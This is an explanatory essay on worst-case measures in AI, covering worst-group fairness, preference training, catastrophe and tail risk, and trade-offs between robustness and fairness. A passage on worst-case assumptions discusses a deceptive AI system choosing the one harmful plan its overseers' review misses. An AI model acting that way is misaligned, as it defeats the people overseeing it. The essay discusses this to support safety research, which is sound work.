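Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, because the law or users' privacy prevents them from collecting that information. They can estimate it instead, as analysts in US healthcare do when they estimate patients' race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) corrects measured disparities for errors in such estimates, but notes that the estimates may be much less accurate for the smallest groups, which also have the least data.

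Another option is to assume only a minimum group size. If ten of 100 people have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.1. The worst fifth consists of those ten people and ten others, so its average loss is 0.5, and the worst tenth averages 1. These are the tail averages described earlier. If every group of interest contains at least 20 of the 100 people, no group's average loss can exceed 0.5. The developer can therefore limit the worst-group loss without group labels.

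Hashimoto and colleagues used this idea for training in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They were worried about a feedback loop in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next training data contains fewer examples from them and the next version serves them even worse. A model that starts out slightly worse for a minority could end up useless to that group while its average loss looks fine, because the average covers only the people who stayed.

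*Alpha and Prejudice* describes a method that trains a model against the worst reweighting of the data, within a limit that depends on the smallest group's assumed share. For the 100 people and a minimum share of one fifth, the paper's formula for the limit allows all of the weight to go to the ten failures, so the measure is 1, twice the tail average of 0.5. This is a valid but pessimistic upper bound on any group's loss.

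*Alpha and Prejudice* identifies two difficulties in training a model to reduce the tail average. When the assumed minimum share is small, each training step uses few examples, and the model performs worse. Some examples also have a high loss because they are outliers, such as records with a wrong label, so a method that concentrates on high losses may learn from mistakes in the data. The paper's own method weights examples by how much learning from them would reduce the tail average, rather than by loss alone, and tries to remove outliers.

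The minimum share has to come from somewhere, and the paper describes a way to estimate it while protecting privacy. Each person privately flips a coin and gives their true gender if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. A woman therefore answers "female" three quarters of the time and a man one quarter of the time. If α is the true share of women and β the share of "female" answers, then

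β = ¾α + ¼(1 − α), so α = 2β − ½

If 30% of people answer "female", the estimated share of women is 10%. The developer learns roughly how large the group is, but no individual's answer reveals that person's gender.

### From groups toward individuals

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses a minimum subpopulation size to evaluate finished models. The analyst chooses some attributes, such as age and race, and a minimum share α. The measure is the highest average loss among all subpopulations that the attributes can define and that make up at least α of the whole. This includes intersections of the attributes without the analyst having to list them.

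The choice of attributes matters as much as α. Suppose 50 of the 100 people are young and 50 are old, and eight of the ten failures are among the old. If age is the only attribute, the evaluation gives every old person the same expected loss of 8/50, or 0.16. The worst fifth therefore scores 0.16, compared with 0.5 when the analyst could pick out individuals by their results. The measure approaches that individual version when the attributes are very detailed, and stays close to an ordinary group comparison when there is a single coarse attribute.

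The analyst can observe whether the system failed for each person, but not the expected loss for people of that age and race. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore train a second model to predict the loss from these attributes, then take the tail average of its predictions, correcting for the second model's errors. Their example is a model that doses warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies between patients. The model's errors differed much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set α at 5%, the share of the smallest such group in the data.

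An analyst who can't justify a particular α can instead set the highest acceptable average loss and find the smallest size such that every subpopulation at least that large stays within it. For the 100 people, treated as individuals again, a limit of 0.25 gives a threshold of 40%, because the worst 40 people have an average loss of 10/40. A smaller threshold is better, and 40% is poor because it gives no assurance about most minorities, which are smaller than that.

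As α shrinks, the measure covers smaller and smaller groups, and finally only the single person with the highest loss. At that point it can miss inequality between groups. Hertweck and colleagues compare two ways of distributing hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 among three people in group A and three in group B. In the first, group A gets €10, €30 and €50 and group B gets €20, €40 and €60. In the second, group B gets the three lowest wages and group A the three highest. The worst-paid person earns €10 either way. The worst-off group averages €30 in the first distribution and €20 in the second, so only the group measure reflects that the second puts one group entirely at the bottom.

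A worst-group rule can also overlook individuals, because the people with the worst results may belong to a group that does well on average. As a compromise, Hertweck and colleagues suggest comparing the worst-off 5% within each group.

Even at the level of one person, these measures involve no adversary, because the analyst selects people from a fixed population and leaves their inputs unchanged. Suppose that an attacker, by rewording questions, could make the system fail 50 of the 90 people it currently serves well. Counting the ten existing failures, the worst-input loss would be 0.6. The average loss would still be 0.1, the loss for the worst fifth 0.5 and the loss for the worst tenth 1, because all three are calculated from the questions that people actually asked.

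### A worst-group rule in preference training

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model blends everybody's preferences, so a minority with different tastes has little influence.

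In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues instead group people by the preferences they express and learn a reward model for each group. They then train the language model to maximise the lowest average reward across the groups. An invented example with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% shows the difference.

| Style of answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Weighted average | Lowest score |
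|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Detailed | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

Training on the average favours brief answers, while the worst-group rule favours mixed ones. The groups here are made up of people with similar tastes, and do not necessarily match race, gender or the other categories fairness researchers usually compare.

The weak point is comparing one group's score with another's. A choice between two answers shows the difference between their scores, but not their level. If 8 were added to all of the minority's scores, they would still describe the same choices, but the lowest scores would become 10, 4 and 7, and the rule would now favour brief answers. Comparisons within each group can't establish when two groups are equally satisfied, however many are collected, so someone has to decide. Accuracy avoids this problem because a right answer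 counts the same for everyone, though it may matter more to some people than to others.

### The debt to Rawls

*Alpha and Prejudice*, Ghosh and colleagues, and Li, Namkoong and Xia all cite Rawls as a source for their worst-group measures. But Rawls was writing about how a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, distribute income, opportunities and other goods over people's lives, and accuracy on a test set is not one of those goods. As Hertweck and colleagues point out, he also gave fair equality of opportunity priority over improving the position of the worst off, so a rule that only maximises the minimum leaves out part of his theory. A hospital may still have good reason to put its worst-served patients first, but that reason has to be based on how wrong answers affect those patients.

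## What is the worst that could happen to the world?

Analysts cannot rerun the future to count how often disasters happen, as a tester can resubmit a hostile query or collect more answers for an under-served group. The worst outcomes in W, the set of possible outcomes, have usually never happened, so analysts have to imagine them and decide how far-fetched an outcome must be before they leave it out.

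The hospital example capped the harm from a faulty update at 50,000 patients, but someone could imagine every hospital in the world installing the update and no doctor noticing a problem until all the patients are dead. That is closer to the worst conceivable outcome, which no evidence can make less bad because people can imagine outcomes without evidence. The worst plausible outcome is the most harmful outcome left after someone excludes those that seem too unlikely to plan for. Expected tail harm is the tail average applied to possible futures, which is 50 patients a year for the update.

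### The "reasonable worst case"

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on background information. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) explains that the scenario is not a prediction. Officials draft it first, then separately estimate how likely it is in the next five years and how much harm it would do.

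The scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25%, and in it half the population falls ill. The guide says that the share could be higher, so this "worst case" is not a maximum. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because threats from people change faster. A malicious act with a 10% chance in two years would have about a 23% chance in five if the rate stayed the same, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

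Leaving out extremes keeps preparations affordable, but somebody has to decide what counts as extreme. The register's lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. The faulty update, at 1 in 10,000 a year, has about a 0.05% chance of happening within five years, so officials would either put it in that band, together with risks a thousand times rarer, or drop it. Dropping rarer events leaves out little of the expected harm if they are only slightly worse than common ones, but may leave out most of it if they are vastly worse.

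The guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, one that wears away at security or the economy over many years. The government uses a separate method for such risks. Officials must also show how chronic risks worsen sudden events. The guide's example for AI is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

### Extinction and worse

The most extreme risks are called existential risks. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. The second half of the definition doesn't require anyone to die, so a worldwide dictatorship that could never be overthrown might qualify. A war that killed a billion people would not be existential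 if civilisation later recovered, but it would fall under the wider category of catastrophic risk. Laws on AI set the threshold lower still, at stated numbers of deaths or amounts of damage.

Whether extinction is the worst member of W depends on what H, the harm score, counts. If H is the number of living people killed, killing everyone is only about 1% worse than killing 99% of them. But Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between those two outcomes is far greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%, because extinction would also prevent all later generations. Someone who gives no weight to people who would never be born can reject that conclusion without disputing any fact about the war.

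Other authors consider some outcomes worse than extinction. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), discuss futures with far more severe suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. If outcomes are ranked by how much suffering they contain, an empty world is better than one of these futures. Two researchers who both say they are guarding against the worst outcome can therefore disagree about whether a measure that only keeps humanity alive is enough.

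### When the average depends on events nobody has seen

Suppose that the harm from an incident is always at least 1, and that the chance of its exceeding x is

P(harm > x) = 1 / x^α

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, so very large harms are more likely. The mean is α / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| α | Median harm | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Mean harm | Average of the worst 1% |
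|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | About 1 in 2,000 | 11 | About 724 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | Infinite |

The typical incident is nearly the same in all three rows. When the mean is infinite, the average harm per incident never settles as the record grows, even if every incident does finite harm, because sooner or later an incident is large enough to push the average up again.

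The middle row is more awkward in practice because its mean exists but is very hard to observe. Half of that mean of 11 comes from incidents above 1,000. A record of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and the average of a record without them tends to be about 5.5. That many incidents are also too few to show which row is right, because the usual estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.11, which is larger than the difference in α between a mean of 11 and an infinite mean.

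Real harm has a ceiling, because a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive. If α is 1 and the analyst counts every harm above a ceiling as equal to the ceiling, the mean becomes finite and equals 1 plus the natural logarithm of the ceiling. That is 14.8 for a ceiling of one million and 23.8 for eight billion. The answer still depends on the part of the scale for which there is least evidence.

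Martin Weitzman, an economist, brought a similar argument into climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Weitzman argued that this leaves them uncertain about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the middle, so they should give extreme warming more probability than a bell curve would. He also assumed, as economists commonly do, that a loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, and he let this harm grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to avoid it. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but concluded that the result depends on some upper limit to the loss, which can't be estimated from the data, and that ordinary cost-benefit analyses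 look more precise than they are.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the economist treats near-zero consumption as almost infinitely bad. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that once there is a limit on how much an extra loss can hurt, a thin-tailed distribution may justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. The result is also hard to act on, because the same reasoning could apply to pandemics and asteroids, and nobody can spend nearly all of their income on each of several dangers.

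These replies remove the infinite loss, but the answer remains just as sensitive to the tail. Climate economists can at least start from temperature records, whereas there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a tail exponent for an AI system that escapes human control.

### Evidence about something that has never happened

Analysts usually begin with a scenario, a chain of events that leads from a system to the harm. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps with chances of 50%, 5%, 20% and 2%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of the whole chain is the product, 1 in 10,000. If an AI system doubles the chance of the second step, the total doubles to 1 in 5,000. Researchers may be able to measure that doubling in an experiment but only guess at the chance of the last step. If the 2% should have been 0.02%, both totals are a hundred times too high, but their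 ratio is still right.

A detailed scenario can also mislead. Each added detail makes it easier to picture but less probable, because one more thing has to happen as described. But even if one step doesn't happen, the same outcome may come about another way.

The best example of a test on part of such a chain comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

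The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who had language models (5.2%). The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

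So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference.

The trial also allowed a rare check on expert judgement, the other common source of evidence about catastrophes. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had predicted completion rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Both predictions were too high, and the forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, which was in fact slightly lower with them. The researchers, however, had expected novices to find growing cells much harder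 than they did. There is little reason to expect better predictions about an unprecedented catastrophe than about an eight-week experiment.

The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so even a high completion rate would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. A low rate is not very reassuring either. Participants used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial measured the average effect on novices, mostly undergraduates, but a catastrophe would depend on the most successful attacker, who might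 be a trained biologist with more than eight weeks to work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes similar uncertainty about loss of control. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they would be. The report also discusses an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, and those that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

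### Assuming the worst as a method

A worst-case assumption is different from a worst outcome. To make a worst-case assumption, a designer supposes that some fact is as unfavourable as it could be and looks for a design that works anyway. The stakes may be tiny, as when someone designing a spelling checker assumes the most awkward possible text, although the worst outcome is a misspelt word.

AI safety researchers make such assumptions for several reasons, and people often confuse two of them. Suppose a review catches 99 of the 100 harmful plans open to an AI system. If the system is working against its overseers and can tell which plan the review misses, it will choose that one, and the review will have achieved almost nothing. This is true even if the missed plan is very odd, because the system is looking for exactly such plans.

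A developer may fear that training will produce a deceptive system because most of the systems that could pass the training are deceptive. Training rewards good scores and doesn't search for the most harmful system, so the risk depends on how common deceptive systems are. If training favours none of the systems it might produce over the others, the chance of getting a deceptive one equals the proportion that are deceptive, whether that is 50% or 1%. Showing that one deceptive system exists is therefore weak evidence of this risk, though it would matter a great deal if an adversary were choosing the system. Both situations can occur in the same project, since a deceptive system that training produced by chance may later work against its developers on purpose.

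Cryptographers make worst-case assumptions for a different reason. They design as if an eavesdropper reads every message, whether or not one does, because a method that is secure under total surveillance is also secure under partial surveillance. Similarly, an AI safety researcher may assume that nobody can inspect a model's internal workings. Even if that assumption is false, a solution that doesn't need inspection will still work.

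Researchers sometimes make pessimistic assumptions because they expect their work to do the most good if those assumptions hold. Suppose the chance p of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research advances. The gain from a little more research is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. This supports pessimistic assumptions only for someone who thinks success is likely, who should concentrate on situations worse than the one they expect. Someone who thinks failure is likely should concentrate on better situations than the one they expect.

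Small risks can also add up. A service that needs twelve components, each of which works 95% of the time, will work only 54% of the time if they fail independently. Preventing an unlikely failure may be worthwhile when there are many others like it. People also tend to underestimate how much will go wrong with their plans, which is a reason to be more pessimistic than feels natural, but hardly a reason to assume the worst case.

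In *The Power of Noise* (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defends worst-case analysis for ordinary software. If a component works only when its inputs follow a particular probability distribution, every component that feeds it has to produce that distribution, and nobody can check this by looking at a single input. A component that works on all inputs avoids the problem. The essay quotes the opposing view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks designers should work out the probabilities unless they face a real adversary.

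In AI safety, however, Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. For example, in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) set out to estimate a model's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. This is impossible if the right answers could be anything, because every error rate would then fit the data. They therefore assumed that each input has three parts that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed, and assumed very little else.

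A simplified version shows how much the developer can infer from that one assumption. Three readers each see one part and answer yes or no. Each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Any two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². If any two agree 82% of the time, a must be 0.9 or 0.1, and the developer can rule out 0.1 just by knowing that the readers do better than guessing. Without independence, all three might make the same mistakes, and their agreement would not show how accurate they are. Steinhardt has since said that the paper's statistical assumptions were not really reasonable and that the method was too brittle in practice.

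How far his objection applies depends on the goal. No system can make accurate predictions in a world that can change the right answers, but "never deliberately kill anyone" is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. That requirement might be achievable under much harsher assumptions, though nobody has shown that it is.

### Possibilities on both sides

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead criticize the reasoning behind it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that people who picture a frightening outcome tend to neglect its probability. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people said what they would pay to avoid a risk. They would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances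 of an electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so probability made much less difference when the outcome was frightening.

Sunstein adds that precautions also carry risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both acting and not acting. Hansson makes a related point in his nanotechnology paper, *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004). Before accepting an argument from a mere possibility, he asks whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. For example, publishing an AI model for biology might help someone start a pandemic, but withholding it might keep researchers from developing a vaccine that would have stopped one. If the two pandemics are equally bad, Wald's rule gives no reason to prefer either option, and an advocate can make either one look reckless by mentioning only one pandemic.

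Hansson takes some mere possibilities seriously, giving more weight to effects that are new, that have no clear limit in space or time, or that disturb complex systems. Defenders of precaution can also point out that some choices are irreversible. A developer can wait a year to publish a model's parameters, but cannot recall the copies after publishing them.

Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. A year's delay reduces the benefit to 90, but if tests during that year will reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish it only if it is harmless, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. Waiting is then better, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. If the tests reveal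 nothing and the developer publishes anyway, the expected value is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5, which is lower than if the developer had published immediately.

The example answers the charge of neglecting probability by using a probability of danger throughout. It also assumes that waiting does no permanent harm. Sunstein accepts the value of keeping options open in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), but he points out that the losses from precaution may be irreversible too. A patient who dies during the year of testing cannot benefit from the drug that the model would have helped to find.

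## Does protection in one sense protect in the others?

Three invented repairs to the hospital assistant illustrate how a developer can improve any one of its worst cases without improving the others. Retraining on more of group C's questions cuts that group's error rate from 12% to 5%. Adversarial training cuts the share of queries with a dangerous rewording from 60% to 25%, but makes the assistant worse at group C's ordinary questions. In a staged release, the developer sends each update to only a tenth of the hospitals until staff have checked the results, so a faulty update can harm at most 5,000 patients.

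| | Average error | Error for group C | Queries with a dangerous rewording | Largest accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 2.8% | 12% | 60% | 50,000 patients |
| Retraining for group C | 2.45% | 5% | 60% | 50,000 patients |
| Adversarial training | 2.95% | 15% | 25% | 50,000 patients |
| Staged release | 2.8% | 12% | 60% | 5,000 patients |

The definitions allow all of these rows, so the three properties are logically independent. Because the figures are invented, they can't show which combinations are common in practice.

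The one partial exception is that a low error rate under attack limits each group's ordinary error rate, provided that the adversary may leave inputs unchanged and both measures count the same errors. A group's error rate under attack then cannot be lower than its ordinary error rate. If the average error rate under attack were 1%, a group that sends 5% of the queries would have an ordinary error rate of at most 20%, even if all the errors fell on that group. The best image models still get about 26% of images wrong under attack, which is too high to rule out a group that makes up a quarter of the data getting only wrong answers. The limit does not apply to the assistant, because its attack figure counts only dangerous answers and its group figure counts all wrong ones.

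### Adversarial training and image classes

Most of the evidence on whether adversarial training harms some groups more than others comes from image classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ten classes have equal numbers of training images, so rarity cannot explain the differences between them. These are the two hardest and two easiest classes for the model trained without adversarial training.

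| Class | Ordinary error, ordinary training | Ordinary error, adversarial training | Error under attack, ordinary training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training widened the gap between the ordinary error rates for cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. (The figure for cats varies by up to two points within the paper.) The ratio of the two error rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7, so an analyst who reported only the ratio would have missed the wider gap.

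Cats also gained the least protection, although accuracy on them under attack still improved. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On these figures, adversarial training reduces total errors on cars if attackers alter more than about 6% of the car images. For cats, the threshold is about 58%.

A program that mistakes cats for dogs doesn't treat any group of people worse, because cats are a class of image and not a demographic group. An image's class is the right answer to a question about that image, whereas the patients in group C ask questions with many different right answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could leave a face-identification system less secure for some ethnic communities than for others, but their experiments don't test this.

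Classes can still matter for safety. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is robust on average but easy to fool about people. They wrote down their plan before running experiments on six image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Adversarial training tended to widen the differences between classes, including on ImageNet.

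Benz and colleagues also found clear differences between classes in ordinary models, though Xu and colleagues call such differences negligible. In Xu's own table, the ordinary model's error rate was six times as high for cats as for cars, which supports Benz. Different network designs had trouble with largely the same classes, so Benz and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the images. Cats and dogs look alike, and the models often confuse them. However, the worst class was "cat" under attack but "dog" under most of the natural disturbances Benz and colleagues tested, such as frost on the picture.

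Newer models show a similar pattern. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 22 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. For each class, they calculated the average size of the change each model could provably withstand. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes.

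The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that withstands no change scores zero for every class, so the gap between classes is also zero and is almost certain to widen somewhat as scores rise. All 22 models were also already robust, so comparing them doesn't show how adversarial training changed any of them.

### Which people are easier to attack?

Two groups can have equal error rates and still be unequally exposed to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers that label every example correctly. An adversary who can make changes up to a fixed size can alter the first classifier's answer for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another. For the second classifier, the adversary can alter the answer for 30% of each.

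Combining the worst-input and worst-group formulas gives a measure that does detect it:

max over g in G of ( avg over x from g of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′) ] )

In the assistant example, suppose a dangerous rewording exists for 58% of group A's queries, 62% of group B's and 86% of group C's. The average is still 60%, but the combined measure is 86%.

Nanda and colleagues looked for such differences in networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Their main evidence comes from UTKFace, a set of face images labelled by age, gender and race. They measured how far each image was from the point where the network would change its answer. In every network they tested, images labelled "black" tended to be easier to attack than the rest, and images labelled "asian" tended to be harder. The order of the other racial groups varied between networks.

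The researchers estimated each image's distance with attacks and with certificates, and checked both methods on a simple model for which they could calculate the exact answer. The attacks were right about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and the certificates in 101. A difference found in one network by one method could therefore easily be in the wrong direction, but the results for these two racial labels were consistent across networks and methods.

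Nanda and colleagues call the dataset's racial categories reductive and the task of guessing age from a face flawed. They also used ordinary training, so their results show that some people's images were easier to attack, but not whether adversarial training would widen or narrow that gap.

### Distance from the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary separates inputs that get different answers. An adversary can change the answer for any input closer to the boundary than the largest permitted change. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why adversarial training can make performance less equal, and Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, use it to explain why training for equal performance can make a model easier to attack.

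Both papers analyse two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of different widths. Suppose a model assigns each image a single number. These numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the "narrow" class, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 for the "wide" class. The classes are equally common. The model classifies an image as "wide" if its number is above a threshold, the decision boundary, and an adversary can raise or lower any number by 1.

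A threshold of 2.22 gives the fewest ordinary errors. The error rate is then 1.3% for the narrow class and 3.0% for the wide one, which is harder to classify because its numbers are more spread out.

Adversarial training also counts an image as an error if the adversary can push it across the threshold. In effect, every narrow image moves up by 1 and every wide image moves down by 1. After this shift, there are more narrow images than wide ones near the old threshold, because the narrow class is tightly packed. Moving the threshold to 2.66, farther from the narrow class, therefore prevents more errors than it causes. The ordinary error rate falls to 0.4% for the narrow class and rises to 4.7% for the wide class, which already had the higher error rate.

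Equalizing the ordinary error rates requires moving the threshold in the opposite direction, to 2.00, two standard deviations from the average of each class. Both classes then have an error rate of 2.3%, but the threshold is so close to the narrow class that the adversary can cause errors on 15.9% of its images.

| Aim | Threshold | Ordinary error, narrow | Ordinary error, wide | Error under attack, narrow | Error under attack, wide |
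|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ordinary errors | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Fewest ordinary errors | 2.22 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| Equal errors under attack | 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 2.66 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

Tran and colleagues prove that, within certain limits on the widths and the adversary's reach, the threshold that equalizes ordinary errors and the most robust threshold always lie on opposite sides of the ordinary threshold. The table also shows that equal errors under attack require a different threshold from equal ordinary errors, so a developer who promises equal performance has to say whether the promise applies with or without an attack.

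The conflict in this example comes entirely from the difference in width. If better measurements reduced the wide class's standard deviation to 1, a threshold of 3 would achieve all four aims. Both classes would then have error rates of about 0.1% ordinarily and 2.3% under attack. Retraining the assistant might help group C in the same way if the new data made that group's questions easier to answer. The proof applies to a developer who can only move the boundary, which exchanges one group's errors for another's.

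Large networks have much more complicated boundaries, so Tran and colleagues tested several on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and small pictures of clothing. They added a training penalty for differences between each group's average loss and the overall average. Increasing the penalty made the groups' results more equal, but errors on unattacked images rose and the average distance to the boundary fell. On one face task, the share of images that the model classified correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one was up to 9% larger with the penalty than without it. Minimising the highest group loss instead of penalising differences gave similar results.

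The evidence about people is still narrow. For CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures, the "groups" were again image classes. Only the face images involved people, and they came from the same collection that Nanda and colleagues used. The finding that gaps between image classes widen has much broader support than the claim that fairness training makes models easier to attack.

### Training for both

Despite the conflict, a gain in one property need not bring an equal loss in the other. Xu and colleagues changed adversarial training to try to reduce the differences between classes. They gave extra weight to classes whose error rates were well above average, and they let the simulated adversary make larger changes to images from classes that were easy to attack. These are their CIFAR-10 results for the stricter of two limits on how far a class's error rate could exceed the average.

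| Training method | Average ordinary error | Worst-class ordinary error | Average error under attack | Worst-class error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With extra weight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With extra weight and larger changes | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Using both changes improved three of the four figures but raised the average ordinary error by 1.5 points. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who cares about the worst class, although the model still failed on 69.5% of that class's images under attack.

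Benz and colleagues achieved a similar gain but lost more accuracy overall. After each pass through the training data, they raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy. This moved the worst class's ordinary accuracy from about 30 points below average to about 10 below. Average ordinary accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%, and accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, even though "cat" gained about seven points under attack.

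In a separate test without adversarial training, giving "cat" a hundred times the normal weight raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 97.0% but reduced overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%. A model can score high on one class by predicting that class too often.

In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) object that Xu's method equalises classes partly by levelling down, making the better classes worse. Their alternative adjusts the strength of the simulated attack for each class so that the altered images stay close to the decision boundary. It also discourages attacks from always pushing images toward the same few wrong answers. They report gains of 5 to 10 points in worst-class accuracy over earlier methods.

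Tran and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to cap the loss on any example at 1. Standard losses keep growing the further a misclassified example is from the boundary, so a few extreme examples can move the boundary a long way when the developer adds a fairness penalty. The cap reduced errors under attack compared with standard losses, but Tran and colleagues don't claim that it removes the conflict.

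Researchers are still working on the problem. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticises most earlier methods for choosing the class weights by rules of thumb, and proposes a search method with theoretical guarantees. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives a bound on the worst class's error under attack and uses it to design a training method. Like most of this research, both papers aim to equalise robustness across classes of images rather than groups of people.

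### Can an attack create unfairness?

A model may treat groups almost equally until someone attacks it. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) describes a classifier of celebrity photographs that had nearly the same true positive rate (the share of real positives it recognises) for younger and older people. Small changes to the images widened the gap from 3 to 86 percentage points.

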